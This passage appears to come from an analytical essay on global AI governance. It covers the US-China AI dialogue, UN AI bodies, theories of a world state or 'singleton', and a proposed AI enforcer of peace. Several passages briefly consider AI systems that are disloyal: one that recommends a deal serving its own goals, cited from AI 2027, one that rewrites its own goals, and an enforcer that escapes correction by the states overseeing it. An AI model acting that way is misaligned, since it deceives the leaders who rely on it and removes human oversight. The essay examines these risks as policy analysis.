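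Trump ruled out anything resembling a joint project. He believed the United States was leading by at least a year, perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The models of unequal races suggest that a leader who expects to stay ahead has little reason to share.

Before the next summit, Bessent described slightly more ambitious aims. Through the dialogue, the two countries would share methods for testing AI models and create a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Agreeing on how to test models would help prepare for shared monitoring, because inspectors who use different tests can reach different conclusions about the same system, but it would not let either country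 test the other's models. Bessent's description suggests that the line was not yet working in the second week of November.

### Did the November meeting take place?

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is not publicly known whether their officials held the promised AI dialogue that month. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th and were still preparing the agenda and participant list. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Citing the South China Morning Post, it added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. The dialogue may still have taken place on the 27th, but no result has become public.

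After meeting Xi, Trump announced that the two would create "joint guardrails" for AI but did not explain what these would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent then described the understanding that a human must take part in any major military action.

But no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times, but it does not mention a rule for military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* lists what the governments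 would still have to decide, such as which operations count as major and how much a human must do. A commander who approves a whole campaign and an officer who confirms each strike are both "involved", but they exercise very different amounts of control.

The understanding is therefore at the second degree of joining, because it sets a common limit without verification. The incident channel would be at the first degree once it worked, and the dialogue is a forum where states might agree to either. None of the three removes any AI system from national control.

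Rivalry continued in the same week. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump may also have become less able to keep any promise, because the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress. If China offered concessions in return for American restraint, it would have to consider who would be in charge in the US when that restraint was due.

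A modest next step would be for the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged this at a forum in Hong Kong, according to The Free Press Journal. But speakers at the same forum rejected calls from American company leaders to slow the most advanced AI. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Many American researchers have similar concerns, and the two governments could negotiate such restrictions without first agreeing on how fast AI should advance.

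### Bodies that are open to everyone

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up two institutions with almost universal membership and very little power, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

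Neither body inspects laboratories or sets binding limits, and the resolution confines both to non-military uses of AI, so they fall short of even the first degree of joining. The panel could still help when two leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is, a problem that recurs in the race models. If both governments trusted a common estimate, they might at least agree on which game they are playing. Such trust would be hard to secure. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States voted against.

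In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to help countries cooperate on AI and to give developing countries better access to the technology. Kazakhstan has since joined. This cooperation could bring members useful tools, training and a voice in technical standards, but it would not require China to open its laboratories or share decisions about its most advanced systems.

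The American government has shown no interest in a global regulator. According to VOA, Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he also thought the technology needed careful watching. Xi has urged the UN to take a leading role. The two governments disagree about which countries should take part in negotiations as well as about what to limit. A bilateral channel suits the United States because it creates no commitments to other countries. China can use the same channel while it builds support among the countries a two-power deal would leave out.

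## Would governance converge on a single authority?

Although governments have kept control of their own AI so far, several writers expect a single global authority to emerge eventually. Some extrapolate from the history of states, while others think AI will change what a state can gain through growth or agreement. Whether a single authority would be desirable is a separate question, because a stable world order can still be terrible.

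### The growing size of states

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. Political organisation has grown in scale throughout history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances. If that trend continues, it ends with one organisation. Bostrom adds that a disaster could speed it up, as the two world wars did by leading to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Better surveillance and AI might also contribute, although wider use of cryptography could make strong central control harder.

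*How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024) measures the decline over 5,000 years, using an "effective number" of states that gives large states more weight. The usual formula squares each state's share of the world, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total. For example, if one state has 80 percent of the world and two others have 10 percent each, the effective number is about 1.5. The effective number has fallen exponentially. If it keeps falling at the same rate, there will be a single world state by about the year 3700 if shares are measured by land area, or by about the year 5000 if they are measured by population.

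According to the chapter, projections should not be read as predictions, and the number and size of states have often changed completely within a century. The recent trend has also been toward more states, with United Nations membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 193 now. The long-term trend toward fewer states is therefore some evidence that a world state will form eventually, but almost none that it will form while the United States and China are competing over AI. For that to happen, AI would have to speed up the long-term trend enormously.

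### Wendt's five stages

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that the trend should continue because two forces push states together. Rival states keep improving their weapons, which makes war more destructive. People and groups also struggle for recognition, by which Wendt means being treated by others as independent subjects with rights. He describes five stages, each of which solves a problem in the one before.

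| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since all are enemies | States conquer one another or wear each other out |
| Society of states | One another's right to exist, but not an end to war | Wars grow costlier, and citizens object to dying in them |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressive |
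| Collective security | A duty to defend any member under attack | A state can still leave, rearm and attack |
| World state | A common power with the only legitimate armed force | Wendt expects it to last |

Great powers have the least to gain from the last stage, because they can already defend themselves and treat weaker states as they like. Wendt replies that destructive weapons will spread to small states and armed groups, making it dangerous to keep ignoring their demands. Smaller powers might also combine into new great powers. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 years, but his theory doesn't depend on the date.

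Wendt calls the step from collective security to a world state the most difficult in his argument. He takes one objection from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Thomas Hobbes had argued that people accept a government because without one anybody could kill them. A nuclear state is just as easy to destroy, but it can retaliate, so it may prefer a stand-off to giving up its sovereignty, as happened in the Cold War. Wendt answers that states and their citizens want recognition as well as safety, and that they can't rely on recognition that others are free to withdraw. This better explains why a small state might want a world government than why the United States or China would, since nobody doubts that they are sovereign.

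The theory is also hard to test. Wendt allows for any number of setbacks, so decades without progress would not count against it. Shannon (2005) replied in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objecting to the claim that a world state is inevitable. According to an abstract of the reply, Wendt both neglects human choice and relies on it, and draws attention away from the conditions that could make a world state possible.

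Wendt argues that a world state built by conquest would break up unless it recognised its subjects as equals, because they would keep trying to leave. The same should apply to a settlement that two AI powers imposed on everyone else. But past empires depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders or change sides, and an authority that enforced its rules with machines might not need such people. AI could therefore make an unjust world state last much longer than Wendt expected.

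### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argues that AI could also make countries more efficient to run as single organisations. The argument starts with why companies stop growing. A large company can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating staff with different aims rises faster than the number of staff.

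Suppose each worker adds 10 to a company's output, and coordinating each pair of workers reduces output by 0.1. A new worker has to coordinate with everyone already there, so the company gains nothing by growing beyond about 100 people. If AI cut that loss to 0.001 per pair, the company would gain from growing to about 10,000. Dai expects copies of one AGI, all loyal to the same person, to remove almost all the losses that come from conflicting aims. Nobody would have to write down or merge utility functions. A country could therefore nationalise its productive resources, put them under one AGI that answered to a leader or a small group, and out-compete countries that refused to.

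This is a better explanation of how one AI might come to run a country than of how one country might come to run the world. If two rivals have equally good systems, both can reorganise and become very efficient while remaining separate. They could gain even more by joining their economies under one AGI, but they would first have to agree on whom it served.

A country with a head start might pull away without any such agreement. A one-year lead makes an economy 3 percent larger than its rival if both grow by 3 percent a year, but twice as large if both double every year. Different growth rates have an even greater effect, as the table shows for two economies that start at the same size.

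| Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Leader's size after ten years, compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 20% | 2.2 times |
| 100% | 50% | 18 times |

No modern economy has grown at close to the rate in the bottom row, and shortages of energy, factories or raw materials might prevent such growth. The follower could also copy the leader's methods, as it does in Gan's model of a pause.

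A much larger economy does not guarantee control either. The American economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not managed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. To become a singleton through growth, a state would have to use its wealth to develop a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, which Fearon considers unlikely. This route is most plausible if growth is extremely fast, the leading state keeps its methods secret, and the new technology also overcomes nuclear deterrence.

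### A peace enforced by AI

If no state pulls decisively ahead, a single authority could still form by agreement, and some writers on AI think this possibility deserves more attention than it gets. Competition uses up resources and its outcome is uncertain, so all sides could gain by giving up armed force in return for a guaranteed share of the future. The commitment problem has stopped them, because no side can be sure the others will keep their promises. Courts and police make promises believable inside a country, but rival great powers have never had an institution they trusted with enough force to hold them all to their agreements.

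According to this argument, AI could supply the missing institution. An AI system in control of weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. AI systems must be able to construct such a deal, and the people in charge must trust those systems, though they do not have to understand the details.

Supporters of the argument answer several objections. If a government forbade its AI systems to bargain, its leaders could still negotiate themselves or use other systems, unless the country had already bound itself never to make a deal. Two sides with completely opposed goals could still agree to hold a lottery, unless one wants its rival to suffer and so counts some of the destruction of war as a gain. Inspection need not be perfect if the deal looks better than the alternative. On the question of trust, supporters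 argue that armies and economies will already depend on AI by then, and that the systems advising a leader to accept will be ones the leader relies on every day.

The states could begin with small agreements and extend them. Supporters expect this process to work like a ratchet, because once the parties find a division of power that all can accept, each would rather end competition over hard power permanently than leave the balance open to challenge. The process could be quick by diplomatic standards. The settlement could be permanent, because an AI enforcer would not age and would have no outside rivals. If the parties wanted, it could cover only armed force and leave culture and ideas open to competition.

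Nobody making this argument knows when such a deal would become possible. The deal might not require superhuman intelligence, since a very large number of trustworthy human-level systems could be enough if the alternatives were bad. But building, checking and learning to trust the enforcer might take so long that one state won first.

### Who arms the enforcer?

The idea depends on states giving weapons to the enforcer, and the handover is dangerous even if the finished arrangement would be safe. Suppose two states each have 100 units of force and transfer 10 at a time to the enforcer.

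| Transfers completed | Force left to each state | Force held by the enforcer | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 60 | Defeat neither state |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | Defeat either state, but not both together |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | Match both together |
| 6 | 40 | 120 | Defeat both together |

The enforcer can't protect either state from the other up to the third transfer, and after the sixth, the states can't take back control even if they both want to. Between those points, their leaders have to decide whether to trust the enforcer before they have seen it use overwhelming force. Nuclear weapons would make this harder, because a state that hid a few warheads could still deter an enforcer that was far stronger on paper.

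AI offers a good answer to another problem that Wendt takes from Kavka. Any human enforcer is made up of armed soldiers and police who could threaten one another, with no higher power to keep the peace among them. Copies of one AI system that all pursue the same goal would have no reason to fight each other, but they would all share any flaw in that goal.

The claim about trust is weaker. Running a country's power grid well for years shows that a system is competent, but not how it would behave once nobody could correct it. A disloyal system would also have a strong reason to recommend a deal that served its own goals, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*.

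If states require only that a deal beat the alternative, they can agree more easily, but they also hold the enforcer to a lower standard. Suppose a state values a stand-off at 70, a settlement with a reliable enforcer at 90, and a settlement with an enforcer that turns against it at 0. It should accept the settlement if it sees less than a 22 percent chance of the enforcer turning against it. If an AI race makes the stand-off so dangerous that its value falls to 30, the state should accept a chance of up to 67 percent. Leaders might therefore be most willing to create a permanent authority when they have the least reason to trust it.

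### Do small agreements grow?

Trade provides some support for the ratchet. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 and many narrower treaties came together over several decades in the World Trade Organization. Arms control has a worse record. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. A country that joins a trade agreement can still defend itself, so it risks far less than one that hands over its weapons.

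Agreeing on how to divide gains need not lead to a wider peace either. In 1884 and 1885, the European powers agreed in Berlin on rules for claiming African territory, at the expense of the people who lived there. Thirty years later, most of those powers were fighting each other.

A small agreement can remove the reason for a larger one. If an incident channel and some inspections made the AI race much safer, states would have less to gain from surrendering their forces. A state whose power was rising might also put off a permanent settlement in the hope of better terms later. Its rivals could offer terms that reflected its future strength, but the two sides would have to agree on how strong it would become.

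Critics of the argument also point out that war could come first, and Powell's work on shifting power supports them. Supporters accept that faster change will make it harder for states to commit to a deal, but expect the higher stakes to push them towards one. If one state neared a decisive advantage, the others would have reason to bargain or make threats while they still could, which might keep it from taking everything.

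AI could speed up events without making convergence more likely. Suppose that each year brings a 10 percent chance of a settlement between rival states and a 2 percent chance of a war that rules one out. The settlement would come first about five times in six. If AI made both five times as likely each year, those odds would stay the same and the outcome would only arrive sooner. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a settlement but made war ten times as likely, either would be equally likely to come first. The argument for convergence therefore depends on AI improving negotiation by more than it increases the danger of war, and nobody has shown that it will.

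### Why states may prefer to stay separate

The US and Chinese governments both want to keep control of their own AI. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that Trump opposes any global regulation, while China is more open to UN oversight. But a commentary in Chinese state media, Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, insists that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technologies, and warns that the language of arms control could be used to write existing technological gaps into international rules.

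Each side is also suspicious of the other's proposals. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats Beijing's diplomacy as a danger to the American position. A country that is ahead has reason to oppose limits that would let others catch up, and a country that is behind has reason to oppose limits that would keep it there. A single authority would have to satisfy both. A government holding either position would not accept a body that could overrule it, though governments do change their positions, sometimes very fast after a disaster.

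Deterrence also lets each country survive without trusting an enforcer. AI might weaken deterrence, for instance by helping one side find the other's submarines. This would make a settlement more attractive but also increase the temptation to strike first.

The number of institutions dealing with AI keeps rising. *AI Technologies and International Relations* observes that almost every international and regional organisation seems to have its own initiative. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The Southeast Asian regional body ASEAN is encouraging its members to coordinate their AI rules so that they have more autonomy. Global Times' *What can China-US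 cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* welcomes such regional efforts but warns that they could become closed blocs.

This growth is good evidence against convergence on a single regulator, at least in the near future. It is weaker evidence against a singleton, because countries could have dozens of bodies for product standards, privacy and research while one authority held all the decisive weapons. Bostrom stresses that a singleton may contain many different independent agents, as a liberal democracy does.

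### One body for AI, or many?

Cihon and colleagues studied a more modest kind of convergence, in which one international organisation would oversee a set of AI issues. They compared this with having several separate bodies, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and other institutions.

A central body has more authority than several separate ones. The WTO is so powerful that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of HFCs for decades, even though they are potent greenhouse gases and other treaties were trying to limit warming. A single organisation is also cheaper to take part in. Poor countries and campaign groups struggle to send experts to many forums, whereas powerful states and companies can attend them all.

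Large institutions are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Negotiations over a new technology tend to be harder when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest and when some know far more than others, and both are true of AI.

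A central body can also be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit better proposals for years. If it survives without achieving much, it may block alternatives. Cihon and colleagues add that such a body has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join, but the United States later left.

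Other effects could go either way. When several bodies cover the same subject, governments can take an issue to whichever one suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it away from a UN body that favoured developing countries and eventually into the WTO. Similarly, when talks on landmines stalled in one forum, campaigners obtained a ban outside it.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation, and that locking in a bad design could be worse than having many bodies. They expected governance to stay fragmented for the time being, and suggested tracking whether the separate institutions conflicted, cooperated or filled gaps. Governance has largely remained fragmented so far.

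Later work has sought to combine the two approaches. In *Global, selective, or both?*, von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge (2026) argue for "differentiated cooperation", in which countries work together worldwide on some matters and in smaller groups on others. *Society-oriented AI governance* favours sharing authority among government and other groups because a central regulator is slow and open to capture, though it mostly discusses the role of government in general. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers agree on common safety standards and admit only AI companies that meet them to their markets. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed calls for an international AI agency.

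These proposals could make AI safer without a world authority. They fall far short of a singleton because a superpower could still defy even a strong AI agency.

### Peace against permanent error

A single authority could end wars and arms races between states and prevent a rush to claim the resources of space. Bostrom adds that if states created one before any of them had a decisive lead, they might share the benefits more fairly than the winner of a race would. These gains would last as long as the authority did, whereas a treaty between independent states can always collapse.

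The loss of outside correction would last just as long. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states have been fragile partly because new leaders abandoned the old system and partly because freer countries set an example. A totalitarian world government would have no free neighbours, and new technology might help it control who led it next. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable. If Dai is right about economies of scale, this worry is more serious, because countries willing to put everything under one ruler's AI could out-compete those that refuse.

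A negotiated settlement would still carry the danger, because its terms would reflect who held power when the parties made it. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders instead of their countries, a handful of leaders could divide the world among themselves and make the division permanent, even if everyone acted rationally and kept their promises.

Wendt defends a world state against the charge of despotism by comparing it with the present order, in which a powerful country can kill people abroad without answering to them. He doubts that a world state would be less accountable than that, and suggests that modern communications, representative government and local decision-making could make a very large state tolerable. The comparison is fair for a world state that recognises everyone as an equal, the only kind Wendt expects to last, but it offers little reassurance if AI lets an unequal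 one survive.

Which danger is greater depends on the period considered. Suppose independent states face a 0.5 percent chance each year of a catastrophic war or AI disaster, and that creating a single authority carries a one-time 10 percent chance of permanent tyranny. If the states stay separate, the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent after about 21 years and 39 percent after a century. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, a single authority looks better over any period longer than about two decades.

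States could also wait. If 20 more years of research would cut the chance of tyranny from 10 to 5 percent, waiting would be better as long as the yearly risk of catastrophe stayed below about 0.27 percent. Treaties and inspections that reduce this yearly risk are useful in themselves, and they also strengthen the case for waiting. Nobody knows these probabilities, and the two outcomes may not be equally bad, since survivors of a war might rebuild but people could not escape a perfectly stable tyranny.

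### Could the authority stay limited?

One compromise is to give the authority only a few powers. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces certain background conditions, such as a ban on war, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. It would not need to be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy. A federal version could leave most laws to its members. To keep ordinary institutions from becoming obsolete, Cihon and colleagues recommend periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end an arrangement on a set date unless its members renew it.

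Written rules would not restrain an authority that could defeat all its members together. To enforce limits on it, the members must keep enough force to overpower it jointly, but too little for any of them to defy it alone. In the example of the two states transferring their weapons, they reach this balance after the fourth transfer. Each state then has 60 units and the enforcer has 80, so it can stop either state but not both together.

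With only two members, this safeguard depends on rivals acting together. If the enforcer began to favour one of them, it could expect that state not to resist. More members would help. If ten states kept 20 units each and the enforcer had 100, it could defeat any four of them but would lose to any six, so no single state could protect the enforcer by refusing to join the others. But the balance would have to hold despite new weapons and better AI, and the enforcer could not be allowed to improve itself faster than the states improved their defences.

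An expiry date creates a different weakness. If two states know the authority will dissolve in ten years, each gains by preparing for the race that will follow, and each has reason to start before the other. Letting members leave at any time brings back the commitment problem the authority was supposed to solve. Requiring both states to agree before the authority can end avoids that problem, but it lets a state that benefits from an error block its correction.
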